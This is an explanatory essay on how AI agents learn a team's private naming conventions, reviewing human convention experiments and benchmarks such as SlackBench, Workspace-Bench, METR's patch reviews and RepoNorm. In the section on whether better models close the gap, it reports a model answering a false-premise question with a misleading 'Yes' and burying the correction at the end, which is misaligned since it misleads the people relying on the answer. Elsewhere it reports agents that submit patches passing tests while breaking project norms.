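In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) let each pair build its own vocabulary, then made pairs work together. They wanted to know whether differences in vocabulary could help explain why so many company mergers disappoint. This is hard to establish from real mergers because nobody can observe how the same firms would have done apart.

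The participants were students at Caltech and Carnegie Mellon. Each two-person "firm" had the same 16 pictures of offices, many of which contained similar people and furniture. In every round the experimenters pointed out eight pictures to the manager, who described them so that the employee could pick them out in the right order. Both earned more the faster they finished. They played 20 rounds, swapping roles each time.

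One pair began with a long description of a picture, covering three people, their hair and ties, and two computers that seemed to be showing charts. After several rounds they called it "PowerPoint". Other groups called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". Another pair called a picture "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like a professor whose class they were both taking. The average time per round fell from 249 seconds to 95 by the tenth round and 48 by the twentieth.

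Then one firm took over another. A manager from the acquiring firm described the pictures to two employees at once, her old partner and one person from the other firm, for ten more rounds. The average time jumped from 52 seconds just before the merger to 130 in the first merged round. It averaged 111 seconds over the first five merged rounds and 61 over the last five. All 11 sessions slowed down in the first five merged rounds.

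The old employee slowed down too, from about 50 seconds to 114 in the first merged round, because he had to wait through explanations meant for someone else. The new employee took 146 seconds. By the fourth round both needed about 80. To check that a third person alone didn't cause the delay, Weber and Camerer ran five control sessions in which groups of three worked together from the start, and these groups were as fast as the pairs.

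A merged group still did much better than beginners, who had needed 249 seconds. The new employee had already spent 20 rounds looking at these pictures and finding ways to tell them apart, so part of what she had learned was useful whatever words the group used.

All the participants had just spent 20 rounds inventing labels that a stranger wouldn't understand, yet most underestimated how much the merger would slow the work. Before the merger, they saw both firms' completion times and forecast the average for the ten merged rounds, with a bonus for accuracy. The average forecast was 69 seconds, and the actual average was 86. Of 43 forecasts, 33 were too optimistic. Both firms had recently been finishing in about 52 seconds, so participants did expect a slowdown, but only about half as large as the one that occurred.

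People tended to blame one another when things went badly. In one merger, the acquiring firm called a picture "coffee mugs" and the other firm called it "cupboard in back". The new employee found the right picture and asked whether it had a cupboard in it. It did, but the irritated manager told her to just look for the mugs, and the pair lost more time. Acquired employees rated their former partner 6.7 and the new manager 4.8 on a nine-point scale of competence. The acquiring firm's employees also rated the newcomer below their familiar manager, even though they recognised that the newcomer had the harder job. Some of the other comparisons showed the same pattern but were not statistically significant, as one might expect with 11 sessions.

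Weber and Camerer acknowledge that agreed names for pictures are a very small part of what people mean by a company's culture. But the experiment is strong evidence about names, because it had controls and the effect appeared every time. It also suggests that people who have used "_ok" for years will probably underestimate how much of their vocabulary they need to explain to a new agent. When the agent sends the wrong file, they may decide that the model isn't clever enough. Some will be right, but a cleverer model would have had the same trouble with "Uday Rao".

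A couple of participants asked to talk for a few minutes before the merged rounds began. Weber and Camerer list such a conversation among the remedies that later experiments could test. They also wonder whether a complete beginner, with nothing to unlearn, would learn the manager's labels faster than an employee from another firm. A language model isn't a beginner in this sense, because it already has a guess about what "ok" means.

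### Language models in the same game

A model playing the reference game has to understand its partner's shorthand when it is the matcher and produce shorthand its partner will understand when it is the director. Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi tested both abilities in *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024), using pictures and data from earlier games between people. They didn't train the models between rounds, so the models could adapt only from the record of the game in their context. Models of that time could often follow a partner whose descriptions grew shorter, but they didn't shorten their own unless the researchers pushed them hard to do so in the instructions.

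That result is now mainly of historical interest, because researchers have since trained models to form conventions. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used rules of thumb to find examples of people forming conventions, then trained language models further on those examples. They tested the models in an interactive game that reliably leads people to form conventions, and on references in real documents, where writers introduce something at length and later refer to it briefly. The trained models did significantly better on both. The documents are closer to office work than the game, but they normally include the long description that explains the short one, which the consultancy's folder lacks.

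*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trains two models without human examples by having them play repeated games with each other. The speaker sees a set of images, the target image and a record of earlier rounds, and writes a message. The listener sees the same images and record, reads the message and chooses an image. The record makes a convention possible, because a message that would be unclear on its own can work if both models can look up how they used it before. In games with people, the trained model's messages became up to 41% shorter while success rose by 15%.

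The training had to reward both success and brevity. A speaker rewarded only for success has no reason to stop giving the full description, and one rewarded only for brevity can earn its reward by saying almost nothing.

But the reward covers only the two players. A colleague who opens the folder next year may spend an afternoon working out a label that saved them six words. An agent trained this way might be pleasantly brief with the person it is working with but leave file names that nobody else can understand. People do this too, like the pair who named a picture after their professor.

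A message can be short without relying on a convention. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) describes a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, trained as a speaker with simulated listeners that estimate where a person would look while searching for an object. Its success with human listeners rose from 75.2% to 80.0%, while its average description fell from 15.4 words to 4.0. The model improved by learning what helps people find things, rather than by building a history with one partner. An experimenter could tell a well-chosen description from a private label by giving it to a stranger, who should still understand the description but should often fail to understand the label.

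The evidence is less encouraging on how well models understand private meanings, which an agent needs to do when it reads a team's files. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (2025) compares people with openly available models on rounds taken from repeated games, varying how much of the earlier conversation they saw, its order, and its relevance. It concludes that abstract figures remain difficult for models given only a few examples.

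Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, tested seven vision-language models as overhearers of recorded conversations in which pairs of people matched the same objects over several rounds. A model that was learning a pair's labels should have become better at identifying the objects after more rounds, but none of the seven improved consistently.

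This experiment is the closest of these to an agent reading old messages, but it doesn't show that models can't learn a team's labels by reading. The later descriptions were probably shorter and harder for an outsider, so a model might have been learning even though its score stayed flat. Some of the errors may also have come from the pictures, because models find odd shapes hard to recognise, whereas file names are plain text. The models also date from 2025, which is old for this field. Tests on realistic message histories avoid the problem with pictures.

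### From a half-hour game to a working office

In a game with twelve or sixteen pictures, researchers can count every word, but the game leaves out most of what makes "_ok" difficult. The players invented their labels minutes earlier and are still present. They share a goal and find out after each round whether they reached it. In an office, the analyst who first typed "_ok" may have left, and a misunderstanding can go unnoticed for months. Weber and Camerer ask whether a group's shared language could survive after all the original members are replaced, but they leave the question to later work. The games also can't show what happens when people write records for reasons other than being understood.

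In his 1967 chapter *"Good" organizational reasons for "bad" clinic records*, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel describes running into this last problem in the files of a psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles. His team wanted to know how the clinic chose which applicants to treat. They had full access to the records and expected a closely supervised team to find the answers there, but they had to hire coders with sociology degrees and let them make inferences.

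Of the 661 case files the coders went through, 99.5% stated the patient's sex and 91% the age, but 56% had nothing about occupation and 61% had nothing about education. The files also had gaps about what the clinic had done. The coders could answer 18 of the 47 items on dealings between applicants and staff in about 90% of cases, but they found information on another 20 in at most 30%. Fewer than one file in ten recorded whether staff had planned an intake conference or improvised it. In almost half the cases, the coders had to infer this, sometimes without much confidence.

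Garfinkel called the gaps in such records "normal, natural troubles", meaning that they arose because staff were following the clinic's ordinary rules for getting work done. He thought carelessness was the least interesting thing one could say about them. Staff could record a patient's sex at a glance, but a full work history took up a nurse's time. They also had to collect facts for future purposes that nobody could specify, which made it hard to stay diligent. And they knew that someone might one day use the file to check on them, without knowing who or why, so they thought about what to leave out. Staff developed informal ways of recording things that everybody knew about and that contradicted the official ones.

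According to Garfinkel, staff put the folders together so that, if anyone asked, they could show that the clinic had treated the patient as it should. A brief note was enough for a colleague who knew how the clinic worked and could fill in the rest. An outsider couldn't learn how the clinic worked from the file, because understanding the file required that knowledge. Garfinkel studied one clinic and had no comparison group like the one Weber and Camerer used, though he says the same troubles turn up with great regularity from clinic to clinic.

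Garfinkel says that even people who knew the clinic had trouble when they used its files to answer a question unrelated to why staff kept them. A doctor who understood every abbreviation still couldn't find a patient's level of education in the file if nobody had asked about it.

The consultancy uses the folder to get reports to clients and perhaps to show, if a client complains, that someone checked the figures. Since the folder is for sending reports, a colleague who knew the office could probably tell an agent which version to send from the file names alone. The names would be little help if a manager asked how often the lead had approved a report despite serious doubts. She had good reason to leave her doubts out, since a client might see a file name.

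## What AI models recover from names, files and messages

Researchers have given language models much the same problem as the coders who read the clinic's files, though they often start with something smaller, such as the name of one column in a table. Suppose the invented consultancy lists its reports in a spreadsheet with a column called "appr_dt". A model, like most people who work with data, will probably read this as "approval date" from general knowledge of how people shorten words. But the name doesn't show whether the finance lead or the client gave the approval, and working that out takes knowledge of this office. Most tests of names measure only how well a model reads abbreviations.

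### Shortened column names

*NameGuess* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models expand shortened column names, such as "c_name" for "customer name". The test used 9,218 names from 895 public tables about San Francisco, Chicago and Los Angeles. GPT-4 gave exactly the expected name 73.4% of the time when it could see sample values from the table, and 69.3% when it couldn't. Six people who were shown sample values got 43.4% right on a subset of the names. Sample values help when a name has two possible meanings that fit different contents. "E_NAME" looks like "employee name", but if the column lists companies, it is probably "employer name".

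A model was already better than people at this in 2023. But the people who prepared the test discarded any name they couldn't interpret from the table's description and sample values, which presumably removed many names that only their owners understood. Zhang and colleagues also excluded a column called "glucose" that actually holds fasting glucose, since the name is a full English word with nothing to expand. A clinic's staff might all know that the values are for fasting glucose, while an outsider would misread every number in the column.

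Names from inside organisations were harder to interpret. In *Columbo*, Cai, Sheen and Doan (2025) collected column names that people had actually shortened, in tables from finance, a university, a Microsoft sample database and environmental science. They also began accepting synonyms as correct, such as "photo credit" for "picture credit". With the earlier method, accuracy was 81.5% on the city tables but 63.2% to 73.8% on the four new collections. The likely reason is that models were trained on far more text about public services than about any company's accounts.

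Using context better made up most of the difference. Columbo gives the model the table's name and short summaries of related tables, and has it expand each column name piece by piece. It then looks for inconsistencies, such as "dt" expanded to "date" in one place and "data" in another, and asks the model whether one expansion should apply everywhere. Accuracy on the four collections rose to between 87.6% and 93.3%, although the model never saw a row of data. Much shorthand that looks private is therefore common enough for a model to read once it sees the surrounding names.

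The scoring itself needed some local knowledge. In the environmental data, "site" and "hub" meant the same thing, as did "time 0" and "initial". A standard automatic measure of similarity in meaning missed such pairs, so Cai and colleagues went through the collections and listed them by hand.

### Code without its names

A program gives a model more to work with than a column does, because the program's behaviour doesn't depend on the names the programmer chose. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) changed only the names in programs. GPT-4o recognised a game of Minesweeper from the original code. After the renaming, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game.

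GPT-4o's score for summarising what the code was for fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100 across a collection of such programs, and the score of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, fell from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o lost only about three points on short solutions to competition problems, whose variables already had names like "a" and "n". A reader can tell what those solutions are for from the method, without the names that convey much of the purpose of ordinary code.

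The researchers also asked models to predict a program's output, which shouldn't depend on names. On the competition problems, misleading names, such as "compute_max" for a function that adds numbers up, only lowered GPT-4o's score from 82.9% to 82.3%. Names made of near-identical strings of characters lowered it to 68.7%. A model that works through the code can ignore a false name but easily lose track of variables that look alike.

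Some of the original success came from memory. When the researchers changed the inputs, Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, gave the answer to the old input nine times with the original names but only three times with misleading ones. The familiar names had apparently helped it recall an answer from its training. The test used only 133 programs, and the exact scores are out of date because the models are from 2024 and 2025. The results are still far better than in 2023, when *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (2023) found that ChatGPT couldn't usefully review code after researchers disguised the names and added irrelevant lines.

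An agent can run a function named "compute_max" and see that it actually adds. It can't check the "_ok" in harbour_v2_ok this way, because the report would contain the same headings and figures whether or not the finance lead had approved it.

### Databases with and without a key

Tests on databases come closer to measuring conventions, because researchers can supply or withhold the meaning of a name without changing the data. In these tests, a model turns a plain English question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. To choose the right tables and columns, the model needs to know what their names refer to.

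Luoma and Kumar (2025), in *SNAILS*, sorted more than 17,000 table and column names into three classes. "Regular" names use full words, like "ModelYear". "Low" names use abbreviations that an outsider can usually work out, like "AccountChk". An outsider needs documentation to interpret "Least" names, like "AdCtTxIRWT". They then made versions of nine real databases with each class of name and asked models the same 503 questions about them.

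Ordinary abbreviations did little harm, but with "Least" names every model found about 20% fewer of the tables and columns it needed. Stronger models were less sensitive to names overall, though the newest ones tested were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, both old by now. Luoma and Kumar assumed that every name describes its contents somehow, and excluded random words and strings. So even their hardest names are shortened descriptions, which a model with enough context might work out. They suggest that a company can leave its database unchanged and show the model a copy of the structure with clear names.

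A model does far worse if it doesn't see the names at all. In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, answered 2.2% of 500 questions about a live Oracle database when it had no description of the tables.

*What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the cleanest test of an arbitrary name. The agent had a dictionary that described business terms but not where their data was stored. It could see the real table and column names only in the output of a tool that translated requests in those terms into SQL. The researchers removed this translator in one condition to see how much the agent needed it. In another, they replaced it with a lookup list that gave only the table and column for each term.

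The lookup list makes it possible to split the effect of removing the translator into two parts. If A is the success rate with the translator, C the rate without it and S the rate with the list instead, then

A − C = (A − S) + (S − C)

The term A − S is what the translating itself contributes, and S − C is what the agent gains from seeing the names. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on one group of databases, the translating contributed −18.3 percentage points and the names +24.9, so the total was only 6.6 even though both effects were large. The agent wrote better queries by itself, provided that it was told the column names.

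The researchers then copied 30 databases and replaced every table and column name with a code such as "c_06e4c". Without the translator, Gemini's success rate fell from 76.8% with the original names to 22.2% with the codes. Gemini had been guessing what the columns held, which worked when the names were descriptive, such as "AlbumId" for a column of album IDs. The lookup list did better than the translator in all eight model and database combinations tested, and six of the differences were statistically significant.

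Like "_ok", a code such as "c_06e4c" is hard to interpret because it is arbitrary. An agent can't work out its meaning from general knowledge, but it can look it up in a short list. The experiment doesn't measure how much an agent could have worked out by exploring, because the agent was told not to browse the database's catalogue and its first query on the data ended the task. An agent in an office could open the column and see that it was full of dates.

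### Folders with several versions of a file

A folder gives an assistant more clues than a list of columns, but also more chances to make mistakes. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes five workspaces built for an operations manager, a logistics manager, a product manager, a software developer and a researcher. The workspaces hold 20,476 files of 74 types in total. AI agents generated the folder structures and filled them with public documents, and models wrote related emails, notes and reports. The researchers deliberately added redundant folders, ambiguous names and archives, and experts checked that the results were plausible.

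Some of the files exist in several versions, with names such as "report_v1", "report_reviewed" and "report_final". Of the benchmark's 388 tasks, 136 require what the researchers call lineage tracing, or working out which file came from which. For every task, annotators drew a graph of the files an agent needs and the links between them, with an average of 4.7 files and 5.1 links. They also wrote about 19 yes-or-no checks per task. Some cover how the agent worked, because an agent can write a convincing summary from an obsolete version.

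The researchers tested seven models on 100 of the tasks, running each model in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent). The best combination, GLM-5.1 in a harness called DeepAgent, passed 61.0% of the checks, and the average was 43.3%. Human experts who could use agents as assistants passed 80.7%. No combination passed every check on more than 16 of the 100 tasks.

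Average scores fell from 51.4% on easy tasks to 35.7% on hard ones, which include lineage tracing. Of the six abilities the researchers compared, lineage tracing and understanding mixed file formats ranked at or near the bottom for most combinations. Agents were better at finding the relevant files than at identifying how they were linked. Tang and colleagues describe agents that choose an outdated version because they can't distinguish what a file name suggests from how recent the file actually is.

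This mainly tests search and reasoning about files. Words like "final" and "reviewed" mean much the same thing in most offices, and no team ever worked in these folders, so nobody could have got used to editing a "final" report for another week or typing "reviewed" before the review. In the invented consultancy, an agent that was good at tracing file lineage could establish that harbour_v3 came from harbour_v2_ok and which sections had changed. The agent would need to do this, but it still wouldn't know whether anyone had approved the earlier file.

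### Fifteen channels of messages

A team's messages are more likely than its file names to contain an explanation, but an agent has to find it. For *SlackBench*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) built a workspace in Slack, an office chat program, with 15 channels and about 3,000 messages. The messages link to 14 code repositories and nine shared documents. Each channel follows a real research project that the researchers started from scratch, with people leading the project and coding agents assisting them. People wrote about 35% of the messages and substantially rewrote another 35%.

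The 140 tasks are of four types. In 58 search tasks, the agent has to find a specific fact, such as what Ryan still has to do on a project. Another 48 have no answer in the permitted records or rest on a false premise, and the agent must recognise this and give the right reason. Fourteen require a summary, such as one of an assistant's research for a recommendation letter. The last 20 require the agent to infer something nobody has stated, such as who is taking credit for whose work.

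The researchers tested 33 combinations of model and harness. The table gives the percentage of tasks that some of these combinations got right, with partial credit for summaries. The overall score is the plain average of the scores on the four task types.

| System | Search | No answer or false premise | Summary | Unstated circumstance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI tools | 91 | 90 | 82 | 75 | 84.5 |
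| Gemini 4 Argon in Antigravity | 70.69 | 90.28 | 76.68 | 83.33 | 80.25 |
| Muse Wonder in Muse Code | 81.03 | 62.50 | 71.42 | 80.00 | 73.74 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 67.82 | 71.53 | 71.98 | 83.33 | 73.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 71.84 | 75.00 | 70.42 | 73.33 | 72.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 52.87 | 60.42 | 52.69 | 60.00 | 56.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 52.87 | 20.83 | 51.39 | 41.67 | 41.69 |

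Only five of the 33 scored above 66%. The best score, 80.25%, is within the margin of error for people, which is wide (77% to 92%) because only three people took the test. Three of the systems in the table scored higher than the people on unstated circumstances, but 20 tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion.

To plant a circumstance, the researchers made a separate copy of the workspace for each question and edited messages throughout it. If the answer was that Bob was a free-rider, they took the messages in which Bob reported results and assigned them to other people. They also added vague or non-committal messages from him and cut his part in threads about the work. No single message showed that he was a free-rider, so an agent had to notice a pattern across weeks of conversation.

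An agent needs the same skill to work out from a version history that only the finance lead adds "_ok". But people already know what a free-rider is, so the agent only has to find the person who fits, whereas it would also have to infer what "_ok" means. The researchers also planted enough evidence to make one answer correct, while real records may fit several meanings of "_ok" equally well.

Some of the failures show that this kind of inference requires comparison. In one, the agent was asked who kept undermining a particular colleague's results. The answer was Ryan, who in the edited messages repeatedly questioned Marcus's results but not Brandon's. The agent read nearly every channel, decided that the relevant one looked friendly, and answered Chris, who kept finding bugs in Alex's code. It had found the sharpest language but missed the difference in how Ryan treated Marcus and Brandon.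 To learn what "_ok" means, an agent likewise has to compare the files that have the ending with similar files that don't.

Other agents relied on the wrong kind of evidence. One was asked who was reluctant to take on work. It searched for those words, found none, and concluded that it couldn't answer, even though one person had been declining tasks and missing deadlines. Agents also judged who had contributed most by the number of messages. They sometimes described the contents of a paper's section as if someone had written it, when the team had only planned it.

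The clearest failure over a private label involved the abbreviation "EM". An agent had to find the title of a paper that Marcus had mentioned in a project channel. It found his message, "reading the EM paper rn, will get results later", but not what "EM" stood for. It tried "EchoMimic" and "Effective Multilingual". The paper was about emergent misalignment, and its full title was in another channel, which the agent opened twice without recognizing the title. After 93 steps, it named a different paper, whose title appeared in full near the messages it had been reading. Marcus had no reason to spell out the abbreviation because his colleagues would have known which paper he meant.

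An agent can also find the correction to an old fact and not use it. One question was whether a team had run an experiment with the newer or older version of some testing software. According to early messages, the newer version lacked a necessary feature, so the agent chose the older one. It then loaded later messages showing that the team had added the feature and run the experiment, but it didn't change its answer. If the consultancy changed what "_ok" means halfway through the year, an agent could make the same mistake even with the announcement in its context.

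Agents did better when they could read the messages as files. In the main test, they used search tools modelled on Slack's own. When seven combinations could instead open the exported messages with ordinary terminal commands, the overall score rose by an average of 7.85 percentage points. Reading made up 59% of these agents' actions, compared with 27% for agents with the search tools, who mostly searched for keywords. A keyword search for a label can miss its explanation, which may be three messages earlier and in different words.

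The gains were uneven, with GPT-5.5 improving by about 14 points and Claude Opus 5.5 by only one. Opus 5.5 improved on unstated circumstances, from 73.33% to 85.00%, but got worse at search. A company that wants an agent to notice how a team works may therefore want to let it read whole conversations, though a strong model may not need them to find a single fact.

SlackBench mostly tests whether an agent can search and recognize when a search has failed. Its projects were new and AI agents played the research assistants, so the private vocabulary that colleagues develop over years had little time to form. Labels like "EM paper" appear by accident, and SlackBench doesn't score them separately.

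### Whether better models close the gap

The three Claude Opus models can be compared fairly because they ran the same tasks in the same harness at the same effort setting. Overall scores rose from 41.69% for Opus 4.6 to 56.49% for Opus 4.7 and 72.65% for Opus 5.5, shrinking the gap to the human score from about 43 points to 12. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only five months after Opus 4.7, so a company might hope to solve the problem by waiting for the next model.

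Models from other companies also improved. GLM-5.1, which had the best score on Workspace-Bench, scored 38.08% on SlackBench, and its successor GLM 5.3 scored 65.96% in the same harness. OpenAI's models went from 45.52% with GPT-5.5 to 60.48% with GPT 6 Astra. The Workspace-Bench scores come from the older models, so they probably understate what agents can now do with a folder.

The same model can also score higher when it has longer to think before it answers. Opus 4.7 rose from 56.49% to 67.62% when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from medium to high.

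The overall score rose by 31 points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5. Tasks with no answer or a false premise account for 13.5 of those points, tasks with unstated circumstances for 7.9, and search and summaries for just under 5 each. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the search score didn't change, but the model got much better at recognising that what it was looking for wasn't there.

That should help with unwritten conventions, because an agent that knows it hasn't found the meaning of "_ok" can ask someone. Not every strong model has this habit. When a question about a software problem rested on a false premise, GPT 6.1 Sol began "Yes—the workaround unblocked the runs" and mentioned only at the end that this was about a different problem. A busy account manager may well stop reading before that correction. GPT 6 Astra answered this way on 25% of such tasks, compared with 8% for Opus 5.5.

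But "_ok" in a file name is a harder case than a false premise. If a question names the wrong person, the records contradict it, and a careful agent can notice. Nothing in the consultancy's folder contradicts the sensible guess that "_ok" means approval, even if a script adds "_ok" to the name, so the agent has no obvious gap to report. An agent that scores well on unanswerable questions may therefore still accept a plausible guess.

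A model can do well on tests of expanding abbreviations, tracing code and searching workspaces without learning any of the arbitrary meanings a team gives its names, so progress on those tests doesn't show progress in learning such meanings. Of these experiments, only the ones on databases with coded names test that ability separately. In those, a model from 2026 failed at most of the tasks it could otherwise do until it received a list of what the names meant.

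A direct test would use two copies of the same folder that differ only in one version history entry, which shows whether the finance lead or a script added "_ok" to a file name. The researchers would delete that entry from some copies. The two folders would then be identical, so the right action for the assistant would be to ask.

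## Whether coding agents find and follow a project's unwritten norms

Most research on how AI agents handle local practice comes from software, because programmers keep the evidence. A project's repository holds its code and a record of every change, including who made it and often why. An outsider who wants to change the code submits a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer reads and then merges or rejects. Maintainers reject working code that doesn't fit the project's conventions, and they often write down what was wrong. Researchers can use these reviews to compare what an agent did with what the maintainers wanted, whereas nobody in the invented consultancy writes a review when a colleague misuses "_ok".

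These studies usually deal with norms, which are requirements, recommendations or settled practices for how work in a project should be done. Norms include more than conventions, since some have a technical reason and another practice wouldn't have worked as well. Many are also written in a guide for contributors, so an agent may score well on following norms only because it read the guide.

### Learning names from a project's own code

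*Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) introduced the problem of learning a project's conventions automatically from its code. The paper defines a convention much as Lewis did, and distinguishes "laws", the rules a project states and enforces, from "mores", the common practices nobody has stated.

Programmers often break coding and naming conventions. In a study of 169 code reviews from across Microsoft, 38% contained feedback about conventions and 24% contained feedback about names, although the programmers had considered their changes finished. In one example, the code worked, but a reviewer objected that the names "res" and "str" were not descriptive enough, and the programmer changed them to "queryResults" and "queryStrings".

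Their program, Naturalize, trains a simple language model on the project's own files to estimate how likely each word or symbol is, given the four before it. When a programmer asks about a name, Naturalize collects names that the project uses in similar places, puts each into the code and ranks the results by the probability the model assigns them. It suggests a change only if its confidence is high enough. If some empty functions in a project have a space between their brackets and others don't, it recommends nothing, because the project has no convention to follow. It also tends to keep a rare name in an unusual context, since the name may mark something unusual about the code.

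To test Naturalize, the researchers hid names that programmers had chosen and checked whether it could recover them from the project's other files. Its top suggestions included the original name 94% of the time when it made suggestions at half of the possible places. They also sent 18 patches, or proposed edits, to five popular projects, which accepted 14 according to the paper's abstract and 12 according to its evaluation section. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) describes several programs that learned a project's naming or formatting from its code.

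This works because the code itself shows whether a name fits. In the consultancy's folder, a similar program might suggest adding "_ok" to a report's file name, which could falsely mark it as approved.

### Working code that maintainers would reject

Developers usually measure coding agents with automatic tests, which run the changed program and check its output. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared such tests with a fuller review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the model's changes and judged that none was ready to merge.

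All four reviewed changes that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had documentation problems, and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix such a change, about a third of the time the original developer had spent on the whole task. These are rough estimates from a small sample, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

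In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 patches by five models. All the patches it counted as successes in the main analysis had also passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

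METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate of 68% to adjust for inconsistency among reviewers. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

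Unwritten norms can explain only part of that gap. The maintainers also rejected patches that didn't solve the problem or that broke other code. Their category for poor code quality included both verbose code and departures from the project's standards, so the share due to local practice alone is unknown. They were told to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than a real one.

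Maintainers approved 68% of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted, so some rejections must reflect one reviewer's taste or a standard that has since changed. An agent can't learn a consistent rule from rejections like these.

METR doesn't conclude that models can't pass review. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. Agents' work can do better in ordinary use. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) studied pull requests in which agents had reorganised existing code, and found that projects merged 73.5% of them, though people may have chosen easier jobs for those agents or helped with revisions. The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well out of date, and code quality was already improving from one Claude model to the next.

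In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected project-specific rules from reviewers' comments on earlier changes. Their benchmark, SWE-Shield, links 1,787 such rules to 495 problems in six projects. An agent's patch for the web framework Django broke one of these rules by catching a broad type of error in a function that should catch only a narrower one. The rule exists because catching the broader type would change how existing programs behave.

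In SWE-Shield's main results, the best agent on the easier set of problems, which used Gemini 3 Pro, passed the tests on 77% of them. Of its patches, 43% followed every applicable rule, 36% broke at least one, and 21% touched nothing that the rules covered. Across all the agents, passing the tests was almost unrelated to following the rules. The strongest association was 0.12, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

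The researchers then gave agents the relevant rules and asked them to revise their patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell only from 37.15% to 30.80%, and every model except GPT-5 passed fewer tests after revising. Agents evidently don't always follow a norm even when they have been told it. But some of the remaining violations may be scoring errors, because the panel of three language models that judged the patches agreed with human experts on only about 81% of a sample.

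### How RepoNorm infers a norm

An agent can look for a project's norms before it has any particular task. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with RepoNorm, a system that searches a repository and prepares notes for coding agents. The paper opens with two patches that left something out even though they passed every functional test, meaning every test of whether the program did what the task asked.

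One patch was for Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates such as web pages. The task was to let a function that groups items ignore capitalization. The model Qwen 3.5 Flash made the change, wrote tests and updated the description inside the code, and its patch passed all 171 functional checks. But it didn't add an entry to the changelog, the file that lists changes for users. Jinja's guide for contributors explicitly requires an entry, though the agent's task description didn't mention it.

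The other patch was for Tiktoken, a library that divides text into tokens for language models. Some text contains surrogates, character codes that normally come in pairs and that can cause an error in Tiktoken's underlying encoder. The existing code catches that error, repairs the text and tries again. DeepSeek V4 Flash added a way to process long text in chunks. It kept the repair in the old code but sent the chunks to the encoder without it. The patch passed all 18 functional checks because none of them tested a chunk containing surrogates.

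No document says that new code must include the repair, but a comment beside the old code explains the repair's purpose. The agent had to recognise that the new code needed the repair for the same reason. This norm isn't arbitrary in the way "_ok" is, so a sufficiently careful programmer could work it out without knowing the project's habits.

RepoNorm records each norm in four parts:

n = (r, s, c, e)

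Here r is the rule, s is its scope (the files it covers), c is the condition that makes it apply and e is any exception. For example, a project's guide might say "For new tests, use pytest" (a testing tool). The rule is to use pytest, the scope is the folder of tests, the condition is that someone is adding a new test, and there is no exception. An agent that remembered only "use pytest" might rewrite hundreds of old tests without being asked.

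To collect written norms, RepoNorm finds guides, settings files and automated workflows, and a language model extracts possible norms from them. The software checks that each quotation appears in the source. A separate model call then checks whether the quoted text supports the whole norm, including its scope and condition, because one workflow that uses a tool doesn't prove that everyone must use it.

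Inferring norms from code takes more steps, which He and colleagues illustrate with Jinja's filters. A filter is a function that transforms a value, for example by picking the first item in a list. A model reads the code and finds that two filters, "first" and "random", both return a special value meaning there is no result when the list is empty. This suggests the hypothesis that every filter that turns a list into a single value does the same.

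RepoNorm then tests the hypothesis on a defined population, which here consists of the functions in the file of filters. If P is the set of functions that match the search, I the ones it inspects and U the ones it doesn't, then

|P| = |I| + |U|

Keeping count of U prevents the system from assuming that a few convenient examples represent the whole file. The system labels each function it inspects as support, a counterexample, irrelevant or unknown.

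| Filter | What it returns for an empty list | Original hypothesis | Narrowed hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| first, last, random, min, max | The "no result" value | Supports | Supports |
| sum | Its starting value, normally zero | Refutes | Outside the scope |
| join | An empty piece of text | Refutes | Outside the scope |

The counterexamples make sense because adding up no numbers gives zero and joining no words gives empty text, but an empty list has no first item. RepoNorm therefore narrows the rule's scope to filters that select an item from their input, and checks the new rule against the code again. It also detects that "min" and "max" share code, so it counts their agreement as one piece of independent support.

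Narrowing a rule can rescue a bad one, since any rule will hold if its scope shrinks to the cases that fit it. A rule about "the five filters first, last, random, min and max" would match the evidence perfectly but wouldn't apply to a sixth, while a rule about "filters that select an item" makes a prediction that can be tested on the next one somebody writes. RepoNorm allows only one such revision at this stage and requires a fresh check, which limits how far it can adjust a rule to fit the evidence.

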